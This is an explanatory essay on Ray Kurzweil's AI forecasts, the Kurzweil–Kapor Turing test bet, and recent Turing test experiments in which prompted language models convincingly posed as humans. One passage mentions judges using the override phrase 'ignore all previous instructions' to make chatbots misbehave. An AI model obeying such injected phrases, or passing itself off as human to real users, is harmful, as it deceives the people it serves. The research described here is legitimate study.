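- At level 1, separate programs arguably match people in one narrow field each, such as chess or diagnosing illness. He thought this had already happened.
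- At level 2, computers clearly match or beat people at many such tasks, and people rely on them. He expected this around the end of the century.
- At level 3, a single system arguably passes the full test, but experts dispute the method. He expected the first reports between 2000 and 2010, and decades of controversy afterwards.
- At level 4, no reasonable person who knows the field doubts that computers can pass. He placed this "sometime between 2020 and 2070".

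Kurzweil thought Turing had meant Level 4. If Kurzweil's range was right, what Turing had predicted would take fifty years would instead take 70 to 120, which Kurzweil considered not bad for such a long-range forecast. He did not claim that his own forecast would be more accurate.

To illustrate level 3, Kurzweil made up a news story in which Marvin Minsky complains that the judge knew nothing about AI and had too little time. Kurzweil took such complaints seriously. After a program called PC Therapist 3 fooled judges at a Boston contest in 1991 with "whimsical conversation", he asked the organisers to drop that topic, because a clever judge can find sense in almost any whimsical reply. The closest thing to a full pass that he could point to in 2010 was Elbot, a chatbot that convinced three of twelve judges at the 2008 Loebner Prize, one too few to pass the contest's 30% mark. By his own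 account, the level 3 forecast was at least slightly early.

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) has chapters of predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 computers would still fail the Turing test, but that people would be increasingly confident of a pass within "another one or two decades", or between 2019 and 2029. By 2002 he had bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass by 2029. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he expected a pass "by the end of the 2020s", according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. His forecast had narrowed from a fifty-year range to a date in the first ten years of that range.

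*The Singularity Is Nearer* came out in June 2024. That month the AI critic Gary Marcus concluded from an interview with Kurzweil that Kurzweil had moved his date to about 2032. Kurzweil emailed him a correction, which Marcus (2024) published. Kurzweil wrote that he had changed neither the date nor the definition and still expected AI to perform "any cognitive task an educated human can" by 2029. He added that matching the best human poets was a higher bar and might take longer.

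"Any cognitive task an educated human can" perform might mean what a typical educated person can do, or what at least one of them can do. Kurzweil's remark about poets indicates that he means the first, since the best poets are often educated humans too. He also treats reaching this ability and passing the Turing test as the same event. This is consistent with his level 4, which already included many other intelligent activities at human level.

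### How he got to 2029

Kurzweil's derivation of the 2029 date starts with hardware. By his figures, the amount of computation a dollar buys has grown exponentially since 1890, when the US conducted its first automated census. Computers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and he argues that whenever one technology reaches its limits, the pressure to replace it produces the next. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. He also believes that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

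He then needs to know how much computation a brain does. Kurzweil counts the connections between neurons and credits each with one or two hundred calculations per second. His total is 20 million billion calculations per second, which at the higher rate corresponds to 100 trillion connections:

10¹⁴ connections × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

When machines reach this figure depends on where they start and how fast they improve. In *The virtual book revisited*, a February 1993 magazine column, Kurzweil mentioned a Ricoh computer that could simulate 128 million neural connections per second, 150 million times fewer than the brain. He predicted that machines would close this gap by 2019, and joked that he should have said 2020 to sound less precise.

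He did not show his working, but a factor of 150 million is about 27 doublings. Starting from 1992, that would take until 2019 at one doubling a year, or until about 2033 at one every 18 months, the pace he gave for Moore's law in the same column. So the hardware date depends heavily on his belief that progress would be faster than the usual version of Moore's law.

In the 1999 book he predicted that a $1,000 computer would roughly match the brain by 2019, according to the extracts in *Some of Kurzweil’s predictions in 1999 about 2019*. In 2005 he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second by the early 2030s, enough to match several brains.

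In the 2005 book, Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and considered the software of intelligence even more critical. He expected to get the software by studying the brain. According to AI Impacts, he reasoned that brain scanners double their resolution every year, that databases of brain scans double in size about as fast, and that researchers quickly turn the data into working models. In 2010 he thought it would take until around 2029 to simulate the whole brain. He forecast human-level AI for about 2029 because it needs both the hardware, which he expected in about 2019, and the software, which he expected in about 2029.

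Kurzweil supported his hardware date better than his software date. He gave a starting point, a rate and an end point for hardware, but only a rate for software. As AI Impacts points out, he argued that knowledge of the brain was growing quickly but never worked out how many years it would need. Nobody knew whether scanners in 2005 captured closer to a millionth or a trillionth of the necessary detail. Twenty yearly doublings would make up the first shortfall by 2025, comfortably before 2029, but the second would take forty, which moves the date to 2045.

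### How engineers actually built language models

Computing power grew enormously, but more slowly than Kurzweil predicted. The blog post *kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares his figure with a version of Apple's iMac Pro that cost more than $10,000 and performed about 11 trillion operations per second. That is some 1,800 times less than his estimate for the brain, at ten times the price. Graphics cards gave more computation per dollar, so an Apple desktop isn't the fairest test, but $1,000 still couldn't buy anything close to his estimate.

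According to The New York Review of Books, Kurzweil expected silicon chips to reach their physical limits around 2020 and another technology to take over "without missing a beat". In 2026 computers still run on silicon. In *futurist predictions*, a review of well-known futurists' records, Luu (2022) blames Kurzweil's habit of looking at the shape of a curve and ignoring what produces it. Around the time of the 1999 book, chip engineers already expected smaller transistors to soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed. Luu recalls that even undergraduate courses covered this.

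Kurzweil came closer with the largest machines. He had predicted that a top supercomputer would reach 20 petaflops, his estimate for the brain, by 2009. IBM scheduled a machine of that speed, Sequoia, for a government laboratory in 2012. If his estimate is right, Sequoia was due to match the brain's computing power seven years before 2019.

Kurzweil's $1,000 figure has little to do with how AI companies work. They train language models in data centres that cost millions or billions of dollars and let customers use them over the internet. A laboratory with $1 million can buy a thousand times as much computation as a household with $1,000, which is about ten doublings. At Kurzweil's implied rate of one doubling a year, the laboratory would reach any given level about ten years earlier. He should therefore have used a laboratory's budget rather than a household's to estimate when computers would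 match the brain.

His account of software was further from what happened. Engineers built GPT-4 and similar systems without needing brain scans. They trained large neural networks to predict the next word in huge collections of text, then trained them further on people's judgements of their answers. The text came largely from the web, and although Kurzweil had foreseen the web's rise, it plays no part in his derivation. In 1990 he had expected a machine that passed the test to need "vast knowledge bases of commonsense information", but language models learn much of that knowledge from the text. In 2010 he cited the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which expected to simulate the human neocortex by 2018 but did not.

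Kurzweil could answer that he wanted to apply the brain's principles rather than copy it. He compared the goal to aviation, where engineers used the principle behind a bird's flight without building a bird. This is a fair point about the general approach. Artificial neural networks borrow from the brain the idea of many simple units with adjustable connections, and his 1999 book predicted that such networks would be in wide use by 2019. But researchers had that idea decades before modern scanners existed, so it doesn't support the claim that better scans would deliver the software by 2029.

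### Does a right date count if the route was wrong?

If AI reaches Kurzweil's bar by 2029, his date will have been right even though the hardware was slower than he expected and the software came from a different source. Similarly, a builder might promise a house by June because he expects the timber in January and five months of work. If the timber arrives in March and the work takes three months, the house is ready on time, but the client has no reason to trust the builder's next estimate of deliveries or labour.

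A correct date would still count in Kurzweil's favour. Scoring rules rightly ignore a forecaster's reasons, because otherwise anyone could explain away a rival's success. A correct date would also support his broader claim that growing computing power would drive AI forward, which does not depend on brain scans or a $1,000 computer. However, the database that Armstrong and Sotala used contains 95 dates for human-level machines, so somebody was likely to be close whatever happened. Kurzweil's date was also not especially unusual by 2006. He reports that the organisers of a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth meeting asked AI experts there when a computer would pass the Turing test, and that the most popular answers were 25 and 50 years away.

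Extrapolation worked better for his chess forecast. In 1990 the best chess computer had a rating of 2400 and the human champion 2800, and Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the champion by 1998. By early 1993 the best machine had reached 2600. At that pace it would have drawn level with the champion in another three years, and Deep Blue won its match in 1997. Chess ratings measured the ability he was forecasting. He had no such rating for conversation, so he extrapolated computing power and had to guess how it would translate into understanding.

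### What he predicted about language

Kurzweil's 1999 book contains several predictions about everyday language technology. Their deadlines have passed, so they are a useful test of his judgement on the same subject as the 2029 date.

| Prediction | Due | On the due date | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| People create most text by dictation, and software is far more accurate than human transcribers | 2009 | No; dictation apps for phones had only just appeared | Good dictation is common, but most people still type |
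| Spoken interfaces are everywhere and handle routine purchases and enquiries, often with an animated face | 2009 | No; Siri came out as an iPhone app in February 2010 | Voice assistants spread during the 2010s, mostly without faces |
| People commonly use telephones that translate speech | 2009 | Barely; the first apps went on sale that year | Widely available by the late 2010s |
| Computers still fail the Turing test, but confidence in a pass within 10 to 20 years is growing | 2009 | Yes | |
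| People interact with computers mostly by gesture and spoken conversation | 2019 | No, unless swiping a screen counts as a gesture | Spoken conversation is more common, but typing and touch still dominate |
| People begin to have relationships with automated companions, teachers and lovers | 2019 | Yes, on a small scale | Much more common |

Kurzweil graded two of his predictions closest to language understanding, on dictation and spoken interfaces, as only "partially correct". He conceded in 2010 that dictation did not account for most text and that spoken interfaces probably would not be everywhere within the next few years, so both predictions missed even by his own grading. He defended his prediction of the translating telephone against critics who had called it wrong, replying that translation apps were already popular and that he had written "commonly used", not ubiquitous. But the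 apps had been on sale for only a few months, which makes them a weak example of something people commonly use.

### Grades from 7% to 94%

Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the 1999 book. He graded 115 of them as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and three as wrong, and the first two groups give his figure of 86%. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that in an earlier count of the same chapter he found 108 predictions and considered 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94% together.

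Others rated his predictions much lower. According to The New Atlantis, Alex Knapp found in Forbes that most of the 2009 predictions were wrong. Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the study of 95 AI predictions, made the most careful independent assessment. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided the chapter into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. A second group graded them through Youtopia, a volunteering website. Armstrong had first graded ten randomly chosen statements himself and found five at least partly true.

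Armstrong (2020) repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions in *Assessing Kurzweil’s 1999 predictions for 2019*, applying the same scale to 105 statements. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, 34 volunteers rated 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and could not decide on the rest. Kurzweil's record was particularly poor on virtual reality, where he had expected people to mistake a projected image for someone in the room.

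| Grader | Predictions | Number | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, earlier count | for 2009 | 108 | 94% | not given |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | for 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2%, and 12% partly right |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | for 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | for 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | for 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | a list on Wikipedia | not given | 7% | not given |

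"Right" includes "essentially correct" and "weakly true". Luu's figure is not comparable with the others because it covers a different set of predictions. Luu used the Wikipedia list that Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur and associate of Kurzweil's, had cited in an article to support the 86% figure.

One reason for the gap is that the graders disagreed on what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list treats this as two statements, and one of his volunteers marked the first false and the second true. Someone who counts it as a single prediction would probably call it wrong or partly right. Splitting can also hurt a forecaster. If three statements depend on a fourth that fails, a grader who splits them records four failures instead of one.

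But splitting predictions can't explain most of the difference. Kurzweil graded 20 of his 147 predictions below "essentially correct", and Armstrong's list had 25 more items. Even if all 25 came from splitting those 20, and every piece was false, only 45 of the 172 items (26%) would be false, compared with the volunteers' figure of 46%.

The "essentially correct" category matters even less to Kurzweil's score, which would still be 78% without the 12 predictions in it. He uses the category for predictions that he expected to come true within a few years of the date, because, he says, he had made them for decades rather than single years. The category does affect how he would judge his 2029 forecast. In a film he made, a computer character fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kurzweil accepts that he would lose the bet in that case, but says that his vision would be "essentially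 correct", since his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries. That is a reasonable defence of his general outlook, but it is too lenient for a forecast that is famous for naming a particular year.

Most of the disagreement comes from how generously each grader read the predictions. Kurzweil graded as correct a prediction that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", partly because people carry phones and music players in their pockets. He defended a prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboard by counting cameras and MP3 players as portable computers. He defended another, that people would typically have a dozen computers on and around their bodies, by saying that a chip with several cores contains several computers. Each reading is possible, but together they favour him. One commenter on Armstrong's results suggested that the volunteers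 may have graded too harshly because they didn't know which products were already on sale.

None of these percentages accounts for how hard the predictions were. Luu gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, largely because Caplan makes very conservative predictions and bets against people who have made bad ones. Armstrong considered even 30% much better than chance and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". His readers asked what the chance rate was, and nobody had a good answer. A useful comparison would need guesses that other people made in 1999 about the same events.

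### The predictions that came true late

Some of Kurzweil's failures were errors of timing. A commenter on Armstrong's first assessment noted in 2020 that accurate apps for transcribing and translating ordinary conversation had appeared only in the previous few years. Kurzweil had expected most people to dictate and many to use translating telephones by 2009, so these forecasts were about a decade early. The same commenter thought that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. The commenter hadn't counted predictions to check this impression, but it fits the failure of the $1,000 brain forecast.

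In other areas his dates kept moving. Luu notes that in 2001 Kurzweil expected life expectancy to be rising by more than a year every year within ten years, so that people's remaining years would stop running out. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, a slip of 18 years in 15. He had assumed that life expectancy was already rising by almost half a year per year, when the real figure was about 0.2 in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By contrast, he has kept to 2029 for the Turing test for more than two decades, which makes it possible to prove him wrong.

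Kurzweil's earlier language forecasts ran late, but that is a much weaker reason to delay his 2029 date now than it was in 2010. At that time, it would have been sensible to add ten years and expect human-level conversation in the late 2030s. The earlier forecasts were late because speech and translation software worked badly until engineers adopted large neural networks, and those networks already exist. Whether they will meet his standard by the end of 2029 depends more on what current systems can do than on how late his earlier forecasts were.

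## The Kurzweil-Kapor bet and the Turing test results of 2025 and 2026

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. It was the first wager on Long Bets, a website that keeps long-range predictions on public record, according to Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014). Long Bets treats all stakes as charitable donations, according to WIRED's *Wanna Bet* (2002), and the winner only chooses the charity. The bet helps in judging Kurzweil's forecast because he had to agree on the criteria for deciding it with someone who expected him to lose.

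### Kapor's case and Kurzweil's reply

In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on the SAT or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, since both depend on recalling facts. Conversation seemed much harder to him because a judge can ask about anything in human experience. People often talk about their bodies, senses and feelings, and he argued that a computer without such experiences "cannot fool a smart judge bent on exposing it".

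Kapor also questioned how a machine would learn enough to pass. Kurzweil expected it to read scanned books, but Kapor thought that people learn mainly from experience and that most of what they learn is tacit, meaning that they cannot put it into words. A machine could not learn this knowledge from books if nobody had written it down. Kapor thought that a computer that had read a whole library would resemble a savant, and that a judge could easily tell it from an ordinary person.

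Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor’s “Why I Think I Will Win”*, called the point about book learning Kapor's most compelling argument. He replied that machines would also learn by talking to people and by observing human interaction over the web, and would have real or virtual bodies. He agreed that emotion is at least as basic as thought and expected engineers to reproduce it by studying the brain. He set aside whether a machine would be conscious, because the test measures only performance.

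Kurzweil also admitted that a machine is at a disadvantage because it must invent a life story, which is harder to defend than a true one. He therefore thought a machine would need to be more intelligent than a human to pass for one, and he bet that this would happen.

### How to win the bet

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules of the bet. A committee of three organises the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each fill one seat or name someone to fill it, and those two members choose the third. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils", who compete against one computer. Each judge exchanges text messages with each of the four candidates for two hours, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. The judges must not know the foils, and all four candidates may make up their life stories.

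To pass, the computer must meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as the median ranks of two of the foils.

Suppose the judges rank the computer 3, 2 and 4, for a median of 3. If the foils' medians are 4, 2 and 1, the computer meets the second condition, even though one judge ranked it less human than two of the foils.

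The second condition is hard enough that a computer exactly as convincing as the foils would fail almost half of its trials. Suppose the judges can only guess, so each one ranks the four candidates at random and calls the lowest one the machine. Each judge then has a 75% chance of taking the computer for a human, and the computer meets the first condition 84% of the time. To meet the second, it has to finish roughly in the top half of the four, which happens only 56% of the time.

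A session consists of at least three trials, but the rules do not specify how many the computer must pass. If the trials are independent, that same computer has a 92% chance of passing at least one of three and an 18% chance of passing all three. The committee writes the detailed procedures, so the number of passes it requires could decide the bet.

The Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, can call a session before 2029, as can Kurzweil or any other committee member. A committee member who calls one must pay for it or raise the money, and the foundation can refuse to hold more than two sessions before the final one. If no computer has passed by the end of 2029, Kapor wins.

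### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test at a competition it had organised. Its developers presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and gaps in knowledge. According to The Daily Dot, it fooled 33% of the judges in five-minute conversations, above the 30% pass mark that the organisers had taken from Turing's forecast for the year 2000.

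Kurzweil said he had not won. He published a transcript in which someone asked the chatbot Goostman how many marbles are in three boxes that hold two each. It replied that there were not too many, but it had forgotten the exact number. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil expected a long period of dubious claims that computers had passed the test, much as he had predicted in 1990.

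He had good reason to reject this claim. The competition was not held under the bet's rules, and fooling a third of the judges would not have met the first condition. A judge with two hours would also have noticed the evasions.

### Choosing between a person and a machine

Jones and Bergen's 2025 preprint provided the first strong evidence that machines could pass a stricter test. The final version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026 with an additional experiment. Judges talked to a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, and after five minutes they had to say which was the human.

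The researchers ran the experiment with 126 psychology students in San Diego and repeated it with 158 people recruited online through Prolific. Each participant was the judge in four rounds and the human competitor in four others. The machines sent their replies after a delay that depended on the length of the messages, so that judges could not identify them by their speed. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

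The researchers tested two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, with two prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human. The persona prompt also told it to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers had tried five prompts on seven models beforehand and kept the combinations that worked best. They also included GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Including ELIZA let them check that the judges were careful enough to recognize even a simple chatbot.

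The table shows the share of games in which the judge chose the machine as the human. A judge who guessed at random would choose it half the time.

| Machine | Students | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
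| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, both models passed, because judges did no better than chance at picking the human, and they picked GPT-4.5 more often than they picked the people it competed against. A model can outscore real people because judges compare each candidate with their own idea of how humans and machines talk, and real people don't always match their idea of a human. The researchers suggest that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also played an introverted 19-year-old.

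Critics had objected that five minutes was too short, so Jones and Bergen ran another experiment with 205 online participants and 15-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. Judges chose GPT-5 over the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. GPT-5 and LLaMa still passed even though the conversations were nearly three times as long, with a median of 22 messages.

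The extra time may have helped the judges a little. Online participants chose LLaMa with the same persona as the human in 65% of the five-minute games but in 56% of the 15-minute ones. This difference could be chance, since each figure comes from about 150 games. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5, but that result is even harder to interpret because both the model and the time limit changed.

### Looking for the human

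Kapor's argument implies that judges should be able to expose a machine by asking about human experience. Jones and Bergen's judges asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in half of the games, and in 19% they asked whether the other party was human. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen point out that models learn from a great deal of text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Kapor was right that machines lack such experiences, but people have written enough about them for a machine to discuss them convincingly for several minutes.

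Judges did best when they wrote something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a common trick for making chatbots misbehave, such as telling them to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges did either, and it is unclear whether these methods work or whether better judges happened to use them. The reasons judges gave most often for their choices were a candidate's writing style (27% of games) and the flow of the conversation (23%). Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

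Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected judges to do better in Finland because models have seen far less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. They preregistered this prediction and ran 36 games with ChatGPT 5.2. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided, so the model passed. With so few games, the test could easily have missed a modest ability to tell the model from a human.

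The judges' most common mistake was to treat colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. Judges who relied on language were wrong much more often than right, while those who looked for a personal self, with memories, tastes and feelings, were right slightly more than half the time. This gives some support to Kapor's view.

Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier experiment in which the judges were rock climbers. The model's answers had the right slang and facts but were unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training. Kapor had predicted that a "smart judge" would catch the machine, and a judge who knows an activity from experience is closer to that description than a stranger making small talk.

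The format of the test also affects the result. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants mistook group discussions written by models for human ones in 39% of cases. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 models into group chats where everyone judged everyone else, and both people and models still sometimes mistook a model for a human.

### From an experiment to the bet

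The bet uses a different test from all of these. The table compares it with the two most similar experiments.

| | Jones and Bergen | Segersven and Henttonen | The bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates per judge | One person, one machine | One person, one machine | Three people, one machine |
| Time | 5 or 15 minutes with both at once | 30 to 100 minutes with both at once | 2 hours with each |
| Judges | Students or online participants | Volunteers from a university database | Three people chosen by the committee |
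| Judge's task | Say which one is human | Say which one is human | Call each one human or machine, and rank all four |

A simple calculation shows what the published results would mean if they carried over. Suppose the computer fools each judge with probability *p*, and the judges' verdicts are independent. It fools all three with probability *p*³ and exactly two with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The chance that it fools at least two is the sum:

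chance of fooling two or more judges = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

A majority vote raises a machine's chance of passing if it fools individual judges more than half the time, and lowers it if it fools them less often. GPT-5's 59% success rate in the 15-minute games would become about 63%, and GPT-4.5's 36% under the basic prompt would become about 30%.

These figures cover only the first condition, and they are not a good guide to the odds on the bet, partly because *p* means something different in the two tests. A judge who guesses at random mistakes the machine for a human 50% of the time when choosing between two candidates, but 75% of the time when the judge knows that one of four candidates is a machine and guesses which. So the bet's first condition is easier for the computer than 59% suggests.

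Tests in which the judge talks to only one candidate are closer to the bet's question. Jones and Bergen report one such test, in which judges called GPT-4o human 77% of the time when it had a persona. But the judges in the bet will have three real people to compare the machine with.

The bet requires far longer questioning than any experiment described here, which makes the test harder for the computer. Jones and Bergen's judges divided five or 15 minutes between two conversations, while each judge in the bet has two hours alone with each candidate. The Finnish games lasted longer than Jones and Bergen's, but participants had to answer questions as well as ask them, and a typical judge asked only five. A computer that keeps up a persona for 20 messages could contradict itself after 200, or show that it knows too much.

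The choice of judges also matters, though nobody knows how much. Three skilled judges could identify a machine that fools most of the public. Kapor or his representative sits on the committee and will presumably want judges who know how to expose a chatbot. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, people who knew more about language models did no better than others, but the researchers did not recruit experts, and they suggest that someone should.

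The judges' verdicts would not be fully independent either. All three would question the same computer, probably with the same persona, so if one judge found a flaw, the others might well find it too. If their verdicts always agreed, the chance of fooling at least two would be *p*, or 59% for GPT-5 instead of 63%.

Machine-written text still differs from human writing in ways that people miss. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed judges pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by a model. People found GPT-5's answers harder to identify than GPT-4's, though they still did better than chance. A simple statistical model using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation distinguished human answers from GPT-5's with 92.5% accuracy. GPT-5 was also much better than people at telling the answers apart.

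The bet's judges could not use such help. The rules require human judges without machine-enhanced intelligence, and they count using an external computer as enhancement. Kurzweil can therefore win even if software could easily identify the machine.

### Does a pass show understanding?

Turing argued that if people cannot tell a machine from a human, they have no grounds for calling only one of them intelligent. Jones and Bergen add that a machine can't win their version of the test with simple tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than about half of the people it competes with. Segersven and Henttonen argue that critics who call passing the test mere mimicry underestimate how much a person has to know to talk like a member of a community.

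The best-known objection to the Turing test is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. He imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following written rules, so well that people outside think he understands them. Searle argued that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, neither does a computer that does the same thing. No Turing test result can refute this objection, because Searle grants that the machine would pass. The objection applies equally to benchmarks and job performance, so it is no reason to prefer another measure.

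A more practical objection, based on the results themselves, is that the test measures something other than understanding. Telling GPT-4.5 to play an introverted teenager raised its score from 36% to 73% without changing its knowledge of language. ELIZA, a 1960s program that only follows simple rules, did about as well as GPT-4o. Jones and Bergen accept this objection and conclude that the test measures humanlikeness.

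A pass is still some evidence of understanding, because a machine must interpret most questions correctly to hold a 15-minute conversation. ELIZA, which cannot do this, lost heavily to the humans. But judges who make small talk don't test the limits of what a machine understands.

Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, thinks much of the dispute comes from treating different tests as one. He uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's terms to contrast "friendly conversation", in which an ordinary person finds nothing suspicious, with "aggressive probing" by an expert. Language models routinely pass the first test and, in his view, fail the second. He adds that whether a model is really intelligent matters less for society than whether people treat it as intelligent and accept its answers without checking them.

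The bet's rules allow more aggressive probing than a five-minute test does, so a pass under them would be better evidence of understanding. In two hours, a judge could tell a long story and ask what each character believed, return to a remark from an hour earlier, or teach the candidate the rules of an invented game. How much a pass would show depends on whether the judges actually do such things.

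### Who will enter a machine?

Companies train their chatbots to say that they are AI, and Jones and Bergen note that a language model with no prompt would fail the test for this trivial reason. A company also has little to gain by building a product that denies being a machine and hides what it knows, and the publicity might harm it. It is therefore possible that machines will be capable of passing by 2029 but nobody will build one for the purpose.

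This seems unlikely to decide the bet, because Kurzweil does not need a company's cooperation. He can choose the computer for a session he calls, and the rules allow any form of technology. LLaMa is free to download, so he could hire engineers to give it a persona or train it further to sound human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a press release about the study, Jones says it is relatively easy to prompt models to be indistinguishable from people. The Finnish researchers had ChatGPT write its own prompt from a description of the experiment, instead of writing a persona themselves.

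A more serious problem is that the best available assistant may be a poor candidate for the test. *The Collective Turing Test* found that readers recognised GPT-4o's imitation conversations as artificial more often than those of a smaller LLaMa model, and suggested that training GPT-4o as a commercial chatbot had made its writing too polished. Kurzweil's team may have to choose between a very capable model that sounds like an assistant and a weaker one that sounds like a person, and two hours of hard questions would expose the weaknesses of either.

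### The odds on the bet

Barnett (2020) put the bet to forecasters on Metaculus in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. At the end of October 2025, they gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning, based on predictions from 525 people. On Manifold, where people trade on predictions with play money, the market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% in July 2025. It resolves in Kurzweil's favor only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he has won, so traders had to consider both whether the test would take place and whether a machine could pass it.

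Forecasters expected stricter tests to take longer. On a related Metaculus question about when an AI will first pass a "long, informed, adversarial Turing test", the median forecast in the same month was May 2029, which implies only a little more than an even chance by the end of 2029. On Manifold's *AGI When?*, the expected year for passing a high-quality adversarial test was 2032 as of December 2025.

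The 85% forecast is high for such a demanding procedure. A machine as convincing as the foils would pass a single trial only 56% of the time if the judges guessed. Forecasters must expect either that one pass in several trials will be enough to reach 85% or that the machine will seem more human than the foils, as GPT-4.5 did in five-minute games. They may also have paid more attention to headlines about the Turing test than to the rules of the bet.

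If Kurzweil wins the bet, the Metaculus forecast will have a Brier score of 0.02 and the Manifold forecast 0.16. If he loses, the scores will be 0.72 and 0.36. Both sites still treated the bet as open in 2025, and none of the experiments described here was a session under the bet's rules. Kurzweil wins only if a machine passes an official session by the end of 2029, regardless of how many pass other versions of the Turing test.

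## What was promised of AI assistants in the late 2010s

The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor is about conversation alone. In the late 2010s, the companies that made voice assistants promised something more useful, a program that would understand a request and carry it out. Apple built Siri into the iPhone in 2011, and Amazon launched Alexa in 2014. Facebook and Google then presented assistants that could supposedly plan a party or phone a hairdresser. These promises concern the third stand-in for language understanding, whether a machine can do a job.

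### Forecasts with a date

The companies rarely said when their assistants would be able to do all this. The clearest dated forecasts came from Gartner, an American technology advisory firm. Gartner (2015) introduced its annual predictions by citing "the emerging practicality of artificial intelligence". Its most quoted forecast, made in October 2016, was that by 2020 "the average person will have more conversations with bots than with their spouse", according to TechCentral.ie's *By 2020, you'll talk more to machines than a spouse*. WRAL TechWire reports that the analyst Daryl Plummer presented the list of predictions in Orlando, and that it also forecast that 30% of web browsing would be done by voice without a screen. Press releases from Gartner (2016) and Gartner (2019) added two more figures.

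| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants handle 20% of people's interactions with smartphones | December 2016 | 2019 | Early; people still used phones mostly by touch |
| The average person has more conversations with bots than with a spouse | October 2016 | 2020 | Early; hard to score even in 2026 |
| 30% of web browsing happens by voice, without a screen | October 2016 | 2020 | Early; still not true in 2026 |
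| Employees use voice for 25% of their interactions with applications | January 2019 | 2023 | Early; offices still ran on keyboards and mice |

None of the four forecasts came with a probability, so they have no Brier scores. They are also weak evidence about forecasters in general, because Gartner made them all and at least three assumed that speech would displace typing and touch. In 2019, Gartner put the share of voice at under 3% and forecast that it would reach 25% four years later, which required growth of about 70% a year.

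Gartner, as quoted by MediaPost, also expected assistants to "ultimately act autonomously on the user's behalf". This was the most ambitious part of the promise, but the quoted forecast gives no date for it. Others expected a longer wait. Kurzweil kept to his forecast of human-level AI by 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a sceptic, expected capable conversational agents in the 2020s.

### The people behind M and Duplex

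Facebook announced M, an assistant inside its Messenger app, in August 2015. Griffith (2015), in *Facebook, Google, and the battle for mobile intent*, called it "Siri on steroids". M could help plan a birthday party or wait on hold with the cable company. Facebook openly said that M did this by combining software with human "trainers" on its payroll.

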